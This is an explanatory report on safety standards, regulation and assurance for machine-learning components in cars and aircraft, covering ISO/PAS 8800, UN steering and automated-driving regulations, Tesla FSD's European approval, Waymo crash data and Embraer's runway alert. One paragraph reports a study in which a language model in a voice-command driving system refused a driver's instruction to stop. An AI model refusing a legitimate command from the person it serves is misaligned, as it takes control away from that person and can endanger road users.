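Architectural measures limit the harm from remaining errors. ISO lists options in an annex, including redundant designs, ways to handle unfamiliar data and run-time monitoring. Developers then test the element alone and again as part of the system, and each component test needs a pass/fail criterion.

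The results go into an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence is good enough. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer collects data from them and periodically re-evaluates the argument. The manufacturer can retrain the model, but ISO/PAS 8800 treats retraining as part of a cycle that includes validating and approving the new version.

None of this rules out any type of model. ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as "not restricted to specific AI methods", and the document sets no minimum accuracy. The stated reason is that AI has too many uses and is changing too fast for detailed requirements. A carmaker could therefore propose a large neural network for an ASIL D function and still follow ISO/PAS 8800, if it could make the safety argument. EASA's ceiling would exclude an equivalent network at Level A.

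The argument has to support a claim of what ISO calls the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by what society finds morally unacceptable in a given context. The definition sets no numerical limit like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Werling and colleagues give the standard's target for random hardware faults at ASIL D as one in 100 million hours, but that target doesn't apply to mistakes that a network makes on working hardware.

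Manufacturers therefore have to choose their own limit for those mistakes. Werling and colleagues use a positive risk balance, which requires the system to cause injuries less often than human drivers do. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so with a safety factor of two, the automated system could cause no more than 75.

A target of this kind depends on where the car drives. Human drivers have fewer accidents on easier roads, so the target may become stricter if a manufacturer restricts its system to those roads. Narrowing the operating range still reduces risk, but it does less to help the manufacturer meet the target than it would under a fixed rate like aviation's.

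### BSI's stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how developers might apply the standard to a camera system that detects road signs. The British standards body BSI published the example, which sets three safety requirements for stop signs:

- The component must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames in which one is on the car's planned path and within 80 metres.
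- When there is no stop sign, the component must correctly report none, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

An analysis of the vehicle produces these figures, including the tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins doesn't give. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's speed and brakes. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres from about 46 mph. From 60 mph it would need about 133 metres, so it would have to detect signs from further away, brake harder or be limited to a lower speed.

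Missing a sign in one frame out of 20 matters less because the car sees each sign many times. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second and the car confirms a sign when it detects one in at least three of every five frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the car would fail to confirm a real sign in about one in 860 groups of five frames. It would also confirm a nonexistent sign about once every five hours, which is far too often for a car that brakes in traffic. The designers would therefore need to require more frames or check the result against a map.

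For testing, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well the boxes it draws fit the signs. But a detector that found only 90% of the signs, with no false alarms, could score 0.90 and still miss the 95% requirement. Hawkins says developers must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but the example doesn't include that calculation.

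The model must maintain its score across different conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every one that can occur. The developers had about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of less than one image per sign type in each combination. They filled gaps with synthetic fog, rain and glare, and checked a random sample of the images produced by a generative model.

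The photographs came from Germany, so the developers removed signs that British roads don't use. They also had too few examples of some wildlife warnings, so they merged these into a single class to balance the data. As a result, the detector can't tell them apart, a small loss of capability that comes directly from a data requirement.

To save effort, the developers adapted an object-detection network from an autonomous truck. They trained many versions and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team created the verification images, adding difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

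The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, where haze stands in for fog. The example also requires the model to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. If it can't, the developers can improve the model or the data, or renegotiate the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. ISO/PAS 8800 allows any of these, and another manufacturer could choose a different threshold if it could justify the choice.

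### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262 lets engineers use ASIL decomposition, which divides a safety requirement between redundant elements so that some of them can be developed to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL D and one at QM (quality management), the ordinary development process, which has no ASIL.

By building the rule-based safety layers described earlier to ASIL D, developers can leave the learned driving system at QM, where it needs far less evidence.

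In a decomposition, the two elements must be independent enough that one fault doesn't disable both, and each must satisfy the original requirement by itself. The safety layer therefore has to prevent every collision the requirement covers, however bad the network's plan is.

A design by Werling and colleagues with separate camera, radar and lidar (laser distance-measuring) channels does not meet the second condition. Each channel sometimes misses an object, so none satisfies the requirement alone. All three therefore have to keep the original ASIL, although together they are much more reliable than any one of them.

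The redundancy still greatly reduces the testing needed. In one example, engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss zero, one and two of them respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated chances of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 91,000. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

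### Limiting what a function can do

A manufacturer can also ease a safety requirement by weakening the function. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver. The driver could not control a sudden, violent turn of the steering wheel even with both hands on it, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limiter on the steering force can meet that requirement without perception. The remaining errors are gentle enough for the driver to correct and are usually rated QM. The manufacturer might then accept one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours, a rate it can demonstrate in ordinary road tests.

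The system cannot steer sharply, even in emergencies where doing so would help. Because of this limit, the component that finds the lane has to meet almost none of the safety requirement. This approach only works if a driver is ready to take over, so it doesn't work for Level 3 automation.

Early automatic emergency braking systems involved a similar trade-off. *Automated Emergency Brake Systems* (Grover, Knight and colleagues, 2008), a study for the European Commission, compared systems that brake early enough to avoid a crash with systems that wait until a crash is inevitable. Braking early has the greatest potential benefit, but a false activation could endanger other road users. Waiting reduces the benefit, but the sensors are likely to be more reliable when a collision is so close.

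Some manufacturers also limited how hard the car braked. The effect is easy to calculate for a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking one second before it would hit a stationary vehicle, if we ignore the time the brakes take to build pressure.

| Maximum automatic braking | System with this limit | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | Lexus GS | 38 km/h |
| 4 m/s² (about 0.4 g) | Mercedes-Benz S-Class | 33 km/h |
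| 0.5 g | Nissan Intelligent Brake Assist | 27 km/h |
| 8 m/s² (roughly full braking on a dry road) | None | No impact |

A limit on deceleration also makes unnecessary braking less dangerous, because it gives the driver behind more chance to react. One second of braking at 4 m/s² slows the car by 14 km/h, compared with 29 km/h at 8 m/s².

The public evidence doesn't show that manufacturers set these limits to reduce a safety requirement. Grover and colleagues report the figures without explaining them, and some competitors' systems braked at full force. The study also predates ISO 26262, first published in 2011, so no ASIL was involved. Later cases are hard to document because carmakers rarely publish their hazard analyses. The general pressure on designers is well known, though. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, observes that the danger of groundless braking makes designers more likely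 to choose not to have the car intervene when it should, and that drivers switch off systems that regularly make mistakes.

American regulators later took the opposite approach. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new cars and other light vehicles. By September 2029, cars would have to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62.2 mph (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). The carmakers' trade association warned that earlier braking would cause more false activations and new rear-end collisions. Honda and the supplier Bosch said current sensors couldn't identify objects far enough ahead.

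The warning had some basis. NHTSA opened 12 investigations into automatic emergency braking between 2014 and August 2024, by which time there had also been 28 recalls involving forward collision avoidance. But the rule also requires tests for false activations, in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wanted the rule to take effect sooner. The motoring organisation AAA supported the no-contact requirement, as did two sensor makers that stood to gain from it.

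Werling and colleagues give two examples, both simplified for explanation, of Level 3 systems that also give up capability for safety. In the first, the planned sensors can't realistically meet the tolerable failure rate for automatic lane changes, so the engineers advise leaving the feature out. In the second, the risk of hitting a car that juts into the lane is too high. Lowering the system's top speed would make it unavailable too often, and confirming obstacles less carefully would cause false braking. The engineers find that such cars usually come from a congested lane alongside, so they limit only how much faster the automated car may go than the traffic next to it. Good data on when failures happen lets them restrict the system much less than a general speed limit would.

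### Criticisms and replies

Werling and colleagues object that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 split work that belongs together. A car can miss a pedestrian because of a fault, such as a software bug, or an insufficiency, such as a weak sensor. Engineers who treat these separately duplicate effort or leave gaps between the two processes. The justification in ISO 21448 is that faults and insufficiencies need different remedies. Werling and colleagues agree but argue that most of the development work is the same, though they think the split works for systems with a supervising driver.

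Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the vehicle's safety target into one for the AI component, which can be the hardest step. In their example of a partly blocked lane, the car meets the situation once every 50 hours, and a failure to react kills someone one time in ten. To keep such deaths to one per billion hours, the system can fail only once in 2 million encounters, and it would take about 100 million hours of driving to gather that many. ISO leaves this step to the vehicle-level standards, which is a reasonable division of labour, but Werling and colleagues say those standards are vague about how to do it, and BMW had to develop its own statistical method.

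Critics also question the levels themselves. ISO 26262 assigns an ASIL from fixed tables, whereas a positive risk balance adds up the risk from all hazards and compares it with human driving. The two can disagree. More hours of use, for example, can raise the ASIL without changing the comparison with human drivers. Werling and colleagues want a published link between ASILs and failure rates, such as the one in the general industrial standard IEC 61508. One advantage of fixed tables is that a manufacturer can't choose a lenient target to get a lower level. It is harder to defend the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 for not varying its methods with the ASIL, so that a network contributing to an ASIL D function gets the same recommendations as one at ASIL A.

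Safety arguments can also go out of date after a car is sold. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) raises this problem with AMLAS, an earlier method for building safety arguments for machine learning, because AMLAS concentrates on development. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this, at least in principle, with a full clause on collecting field data, reassessing risk and updating the model.

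Large language models raise problems that the standards barely address. Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover point out in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) that a carmaker usually buys such a model from an AI company. The carmaker therefore can't trace the training data or control the training, though ISO/PAS 8800 expects it to do both. The standard also gives only a few short sections to value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and the system's intended purpose.

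Feakins and colleagues tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns spoken commands into instructions for a car. They gave each model 30 commands for motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took under a tenth of a second, but some models that do better on other tasks took many seconds, which is too long for steering. The researchers designed the experiment to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they would happen on the road.

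ISO's defence is that the document sets out principles for all kinds of AI and doesn't cover any method in detail. A carmaker that can't argue convincingly that a language model is safe shouldn't let it steer, so the gap may keep such models out of control functions without a formal ban. But this safeguard depends on the manufacturer judging its own argument honestly, at least where no authority checks it before sale. ISO is also adding to its guidance. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists an international project, begun in June, to work through examples.

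## Legal limits on automated driving and how carmakers responded

Carmakers can decide how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, but in Europe, UN regulations limit how fast an automated car may go and how sharply it may steer. European authorities enforce these limits through type approval. The limits apply equally to neural networks and hand-written rules, so using machine learning doesn't make them stricter, but they do restrict what a learned component may do.

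The rules depend on who is driving. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible. At Level 3, the driver can look away in certain conditions but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver at all within its ODD. (These levels come from SAE and are unrelated to EASA's AI levels.)

### Regulation 79: steering assistance

Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that hold a car in its lane or move it into the next one. According to The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot In Europe Due To New UN/ECE Regulations*, a lane-keeping system like Tesla's may not exceed 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration in a bend. This acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the bend's radius, so with the system steering, the car can take a bend with a 100-metre radius at no more than about 62 km/h. A limit of 4 m/s² would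 allow 72 km/h.

The driver must request each lane change with the indicator, and the car must begin the manoeuvre three to five seconds later, according to Teslarati. A car that parks by remote control must stay within six metres of the person controlling it.

These limits all help a person correct the system. An attentive driver can usually counteract gentle steering, as in Werling and colleagues' lane-keeping example. The three-second wait gives other drivers some warning, and the five-second deadline stops the car from moving into a gap that the driver judged safe some time ago. Someone standing within six metres can see whether the car is about to hit something.

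Electrek (2019) reported that Tesla had already reduced the Model 3's Autopilot features in Europe and was about to do the same for the Model S and Model X. In a notice reproduced in Trusted Reviews' *Tesla Autopilot self-driving tech neutered in Europe*, Tesla warned that the new steering limit could affect a car's ability to take curves or stay in its lane. Drivers would also get a reminder whenever the car had not detected their hands on the wheel for 15 seconds. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Faces Further European Restrictions*, a later recall stopped the software from changing lanes unless the driver requested it.

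In 2020 AVERE, the European association for electric vehicles, proposed raising the steering limit to 4 m/s² at up to 60 km/h, with the limit falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing weather. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* records that the European Commission, South Korea and the United Kingdom supported the change, while Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. The Dutch expert said that the problems one manufacturer had reported came from its own design choices, not the regulation.

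AVERE then asked for permission to exceed the limit by up to 40% for no more than two seconds, so that a car could cope with a bend that tightens unexpectedly (GlobalAutoRegs). If the 100-metre bend tightened to 80 metres, for example, a car travelling at 62 km/h would need 3.75 m/s² to stay in its lane. Under the existing rule it would have to brake or hand over to the driver in the middle of the bend. The objection is reasonable because a limit that makes steering faults easier to control can also make the car less predictable to its driver and to the people behind.

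### Regulation 157: automated lane keeping

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that drive within a lane for long periods. It restricts them to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The original version, in force from January 2021, also limited the speed to 60 km/h and kept the car in one lane. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW describes such a system in *ALKS* as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. Drivers had to take over once traffic sped up, and they could not use the system at all on country roads or city streets.

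Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the original version of UN R157 had taken effect. Most of the countries that commented were fairly supportive, but Switzerland objected to the speed (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*). The higher limit came into force in January 2023, along with permission to change lanes.

The manufacturer has to declare a maximum speed for the car, which can be below 130 km/h, based on how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect objects. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from its highest operating speed. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 148 metres from 130 km/h, so its sensors must detect objects about four times as far ahead at the higher speed.

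The regulators allow speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can also change lanes when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, so that it doesn't have to stop in fast traffic.

The regulation also specifies collisions that the car must avoid. If another car cuts in at a lower, steady speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than

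v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The formula allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². For an automated car at 60 km/h and an intruder at 40 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. At 130 and 80 km/h, it is 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres.

The regulation acknowledges that a system may be unable to avoid every collision in conditions the regulation does not describe. In those conditions, it requires only that the system not switch off or unreasonably change its strategy. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority's technical service through an audit, track tests and road tests. The guarantee is precise for a few situations, and in all others it depends on the assessors' judgement of the manufacturer's safety work.

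### Regulation 171: supervised driving

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems that can do much of the driving while the driver supervises. It came into force on 22 September 2024 (UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024)). Its main restrictions concern the driver's role, because people have little reason to keep watching a system that rarely makes mistakes. Drivers lost hands-free driving and overtaking initiated by the car.

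Regulators have since loosened both restrictions, though not smoothly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises amendments meant to let systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip some requests for the driver to hold the wheel. A later amendment removed the references to system-initiated manoeuvres because the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving them (GlobalAutoRegs).

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed more amendments, which would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called this technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that the changes would bring driver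 assistance too close to automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs). The concern is that the car would do nearly everything a Level 3 car does while the driver kept all the responsibility.

### A UN regulation for cars without drivers

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. The rules cover cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The version for countries with type approval will be Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs).

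Regulation 185 depends much less on limits for individual functions. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach, but under Regulation 185 an authority judges the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. The manufacturer can propose a wider ODD if it has evidence to support it.

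Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the UN agreement, countries can object for a period after the forum adopts a regulation, and a country can also choose not to apply a new regulation from its starting date (United Nations (2026)). The text of Regulation 157 was dated 24 June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021 (United Nations). On the same calendar, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027. National traffic laws still determine whether a car may drive with nobody responsible inside it.

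### Selling first in the United States

Under self-certification, Tesla could release Full Self-Driving (FSD), its supervised system for city streets, without prior federal approval. From November 2022 it offered FSD to every North American customer who had paid for it.

In early 2022, Tesla issued a recall to remove a feature that let its cars roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs on every approach. Another recall, in February 2023, covered about 363,000 cars whose software could break traffic rules at junctions or exceed speed limits. European type approval is supposed to catch such behaviour before sale, but American drivers get new functions sooner and regulators can see how they perform on real roads.

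Questions about driver monitoring also came after release. In September 2026, a member of Congress asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films show that the safeguard can fail, but not how common the problem is.

Some automated vehicles in the United States do need prior approval. California requires permits for vehicles that drive themselves, and in October 2023 it suspended the taxi company Cruise's permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service about a year later. Carmakers don't need this kind of permit if they keep a human supervisor, so they have a reason to prefer Level 2.

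### One system, two versions

Tesla's FSD offers the clearest comparison between the European and US regimes because Tesla sells it in both. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version in April 2026, but it stresses that the European and US software versions differ and are not directly comparable.

Tesla needed both Regulation 171 and Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law to get this approval. Article 39 lets a country approve new technology that doesn't fit existing rules if it is at least as safe. Ford had already used it for hands-free motorway driving. Tesla's approval is valid only in the Netherlands until other countries accept it or the EU votes to extend it. In its letter to the authority, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC complained that the system appeared to go beyond even the January amendments.

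Tesla submitted documents covering more than 400 requirements, along with results from over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers (Electrek, 2026). The Dutch authority, RDW, ran more than 1,000 tests of its own, spent over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that RDW compared test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics. RDW also requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones.

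The authority first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after questions in the Dutch parliament in June it said only "at least as safe". It also reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents, without defining "relevant". Even if there were no fatal crashes, the rule of thumb from the first section gives an upper bound of one per 8 million kilometres. That is roughly 20 times the American rate of road deaths, so the figure provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

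Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Tesla asked the authority to keep the safety file confidential. Tesla's *Article 39* page compares collision rates with and without FSD by road type and period, but acknowledges that it can't fully control for driving conditions. This matters because drivers may turn the system on when driving is easy and take over when it gets difficult. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) says Reuters found the evidence weaker than Tesla claimed. Tesla also pressed the Dutch authority to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*).

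That bill was small for a company of Tesla's size, and the delay was a greater burden. European drivers got the system almost three and a half years after its general release in North America. The Dutch review took up only about half of that time, and Tesla could have applied for an exemption earlier, so regulators were not responsible for the whole delay.

The European version has since become more restricted. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but in November 2026 the Dutch authority approved Tesla's request to reduce this to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had asked for both the lower margin and a new name in return for its vote (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*,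 a 2026 Chinese news report from 凤凰网).

Later in November the authority approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). Drivers will also get faster warnings when they stop paying attention (Cimino (2026), in *Pourquoi le FSD de Tesla sera-t-il plus strict en Europe qu'aux États-Unis ?*).

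These differences affect what drivers can do, but not all of them are capability given up for a guarantee. A car that can no longer exceed the speed limit by 50% has mostly lost the ability to do something illegal. The hands-on rule is a better example of the trade-off, since it removes a convenience to make sure that someone can intervene.

Ten member states had accepted the approval by early November. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. They may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first (Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

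### What happened to Level 3 cars

Level 3 cars allowed drivers to look away from the road, which Tesla's system doesn't. The tradeoff was that their automation worked on few roads and mostly at low speeds.

| System | Where and when | Maximum speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | Planned for Europe from 2017 | 60 km/h | Cancelled |
| Honda Legend | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | 100 cars, for lease only |
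| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, 2022 | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h from 2025 | Left out of the revised S-Class in 2026 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Nevada and California, 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | As above |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | Reportedly dropped from the revised 7 Series in 2026 |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Announced in 2025 | 37 mph (60 km/h) | Shelved before launch |

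Audi's system came before Regulation 157, and The Drive attributes its cancellation at least partly to regulatory problems. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021. In Germany its system cost at least €5,000 and worked on about 13,000 kilometres of motorway. Drivers could use the faster version only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

Carmakers have published little about sales. California's records showed only 65 cars with the Mercedes system by April 2024. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave the system out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Mercedes shifted its focus to a supervised system that also works in cities, although it still plans a faster Level 3 system for later in the decade. In August 2025, Reuters had reported similar problems with demand and costs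 at Stellantis, as well as technical difficulties.

Mercedes thus replaced a narrow system that took responsibility for the driving with a broad one that leaves it to the driver. This is the opposite of the trade expected from the aviation argument, since Mercedes gained a more capable car but makes a weaker claim about what happens when nobody is watching the road.

### The crash record of driverless taxis

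Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has progressed furthest in operating cars without a human driver. Its taxis operate only in areas it has mapped in detail, so they can't take a passenger to an address outside them. Waymo chose this limit, which no federal rule requires, so that it could prepare and test the system for particular streets.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars and human drivers. They counted all of Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates, matched by location, vehicle type and road type.

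Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The estimated reduction in crashes causing serious or fatal injuries was 85%, but this figure is much less certain because it is based on very few crashes. None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

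Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA under a federal order, so it can't simply leave out the bad ones. Police records miss some human crashes, which makes human drivers look safer unless researchers correct for it. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

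However, Waymo's own employees did the comparison with human drivers, using mileage the company supplied. Matching by area and type of road doesn't make the trips identical, since Waymo can choose when and where its cars drive. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

The study covers too few miles to establish a death rate by itself. At the American death rate used in the first section, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so we could infer little from either zero or one death. The distance is about a fifth of the 294 million death-free miles calculated in that section. Waymo has driven much further since, but it also keeps changing its software.

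An average can also hide a particular weakness, as in the earlier example of a network that fails only in fog. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

The crash record therefore provides a statistical guarantee, which is fairly strong for injuries on the kinds of streets where Waymo operated. It is weak evidence about safety in other cities or in snow. It became available only after the cars had driven millions of miles, so a regulator that required this evidence before allowing any driverless service would never receive it.

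### Why carmakers chose as they did

Regulation clearly explains some of these choices. Tesla cut its steering and lane-change features in Europe to comply with Regulation 79 but kept them elsewhere, and the new speed margin applies only in Europe.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for the slow speeds of Level 3 cars. Mercedes limited its American system to 40 mph even though the United States had no federal limit, and its European system took two years to reach 95 km/h after the legal limit there rose to 130 km/h in 2023. The European delay is stronger evidence, because Mercedes may have built its American version around a European design. The requirement that still mattered was to detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop in time, which any responsible manufacturer would need to do even without regulation.

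Sensor cost fits this evidence better. Mercedes used lidar and duplicate steering and braking systems because the car has to stay safe while the driver takes over. A supervised system can rely on the driver for some of that safety and use cheaper equipment. Sensor cost and the need for assurance overlap as explanations, since much of the extra equipment is there to provide assurance.

Liability also gives carmakers a reason to prefer supervised systems. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system caused, whereas RDW holds the driver responsible when a Tesla is using FSD. But supervision does not fully protect the carmaker. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Mercedes had also accepted liability for several years before it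 paused its system, so liability alone probably did not cause the change.

The reports on Mercedes and Stellantis both cite weak demand, which is partly a result of the limits. Few people will pay thousands of euros for a guarantee that covers very little of their driving, letting them look away only in traffic jams on certain motorways. A system that worked at 130 km/h in most weather might sell well, and General Motors still plans to let drivers look away on motorways from 2028.

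## What aircraft and avionics makers chose to build

Aircraft makers have put far fewer learned components into service than carmakers have. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* and AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* both reported in 2025 that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named the two products most likely to change that in Europe: a system that warns pilots that they may run off the end of a runway, and one that uses cameras to spot nearby aircraft. By December 2026 EASA had apparently approved the runway system but not the camera system.

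Both products use machine learning only to advise the pilot. Manufacturers have also restricted machine learning to use on the ground, automated flight without it, or postponed their plans.

| Choice | Example | Main alternative | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in an advisory function | Embraer's runway overrun alert | Conventional calculation | Apparently approved in Brazil and the EU |
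| Learning in an advisory function | Collins's cruise altitude adviser | Slower conventional algorithm | FAA has agreed what evidence it needs |
| Learning in an advisory function | Daedalean's traffic detector | Pilot's eyes and radio-based traffic systems | Apparently not certified |
| Learning in a ground or maintenance tool | Visual inspection for defects | Human inspector | Not part of the aircraft's equipment |
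| Automation without learning | Garmin's emergency Autoland | Landing system that uses a camera and a network | Approved by the FAA in 2020 |
| Plans postponed | Daedalean's emergency landing system | Autoland | Planned for 2024, apparently not certified |

None of these companies appears to have published a test of its product against the alternative, so outsiders can compare what the products do but not how well they do it.

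### Embraer's runway alert

Pilots normally calculate their landing distance before they arrive, but conditions can change in the meantime. According to Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*, Embraer's version of a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) repeats the calculation throughout the final approach, using the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability and the state of the runway. An alert in the air gives the crew time to abandon the landing. After touchdown, the crew can respond to an alert by braking harder.

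In December 2025 Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) on an Embraer aircraft. A special condition sets extra requirements for a feature that existing rules don't cover, and EASA also uses them to apply its AI guidance to current projects. ANAC describes the system as Level 1, limited to warnings and built on frozen neural networks. *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) reports that EASA approved the ROAAS on Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, after ANAC had certified it.

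These are probably the same system, but nobody has fully confirmed it publicly. ANAC didn't name the aircraft, and Embraer also makes business jets. Donald and Air Data News both mention Embraer's algorithms but don't describe any as learned. But Dubois had reported that an overrun system might be EASA's first AI approval, and Embraer has patented an overrun warning that uses a neural network. If they are the same, the E2's system is probably the first learned component that EASA has approved for an airliner's cockpit.

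ANAC didn't state an assurance level either. Under EASA's ceiling, it would be C or D unless the agency made an exception. A low level is plausible for a warning, because a crew that gets no alert still has its own landing calculation and view of the runway.

Embraer probably had to provide the function whether or not it used machine learning. EASA's specifications for large aircraft require some kind of ROAAS on new aircraft, according to *An Embedded Decision Support System for Runway Safety and Excursion Avoidance* (2024). ANAC says neural networks were chosen because they use little memory and processing power.

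The patent lists eight inputs: pressure altitude, air temperature, wind speed, weight, airspeed, autobrake setting, runway slope and runway condition. A lookup table with only ten values for each would have 100 million entries and take up 400 MB at four bytes per entry. Embraer hasn't published the size of its networks, but as an illustration, one with two hidden layers of 50 nodes each would have 3,051 parameters and take up about 12 kB. Solving the landing equations directly would also avoid the table, but would need more processing during the approach.

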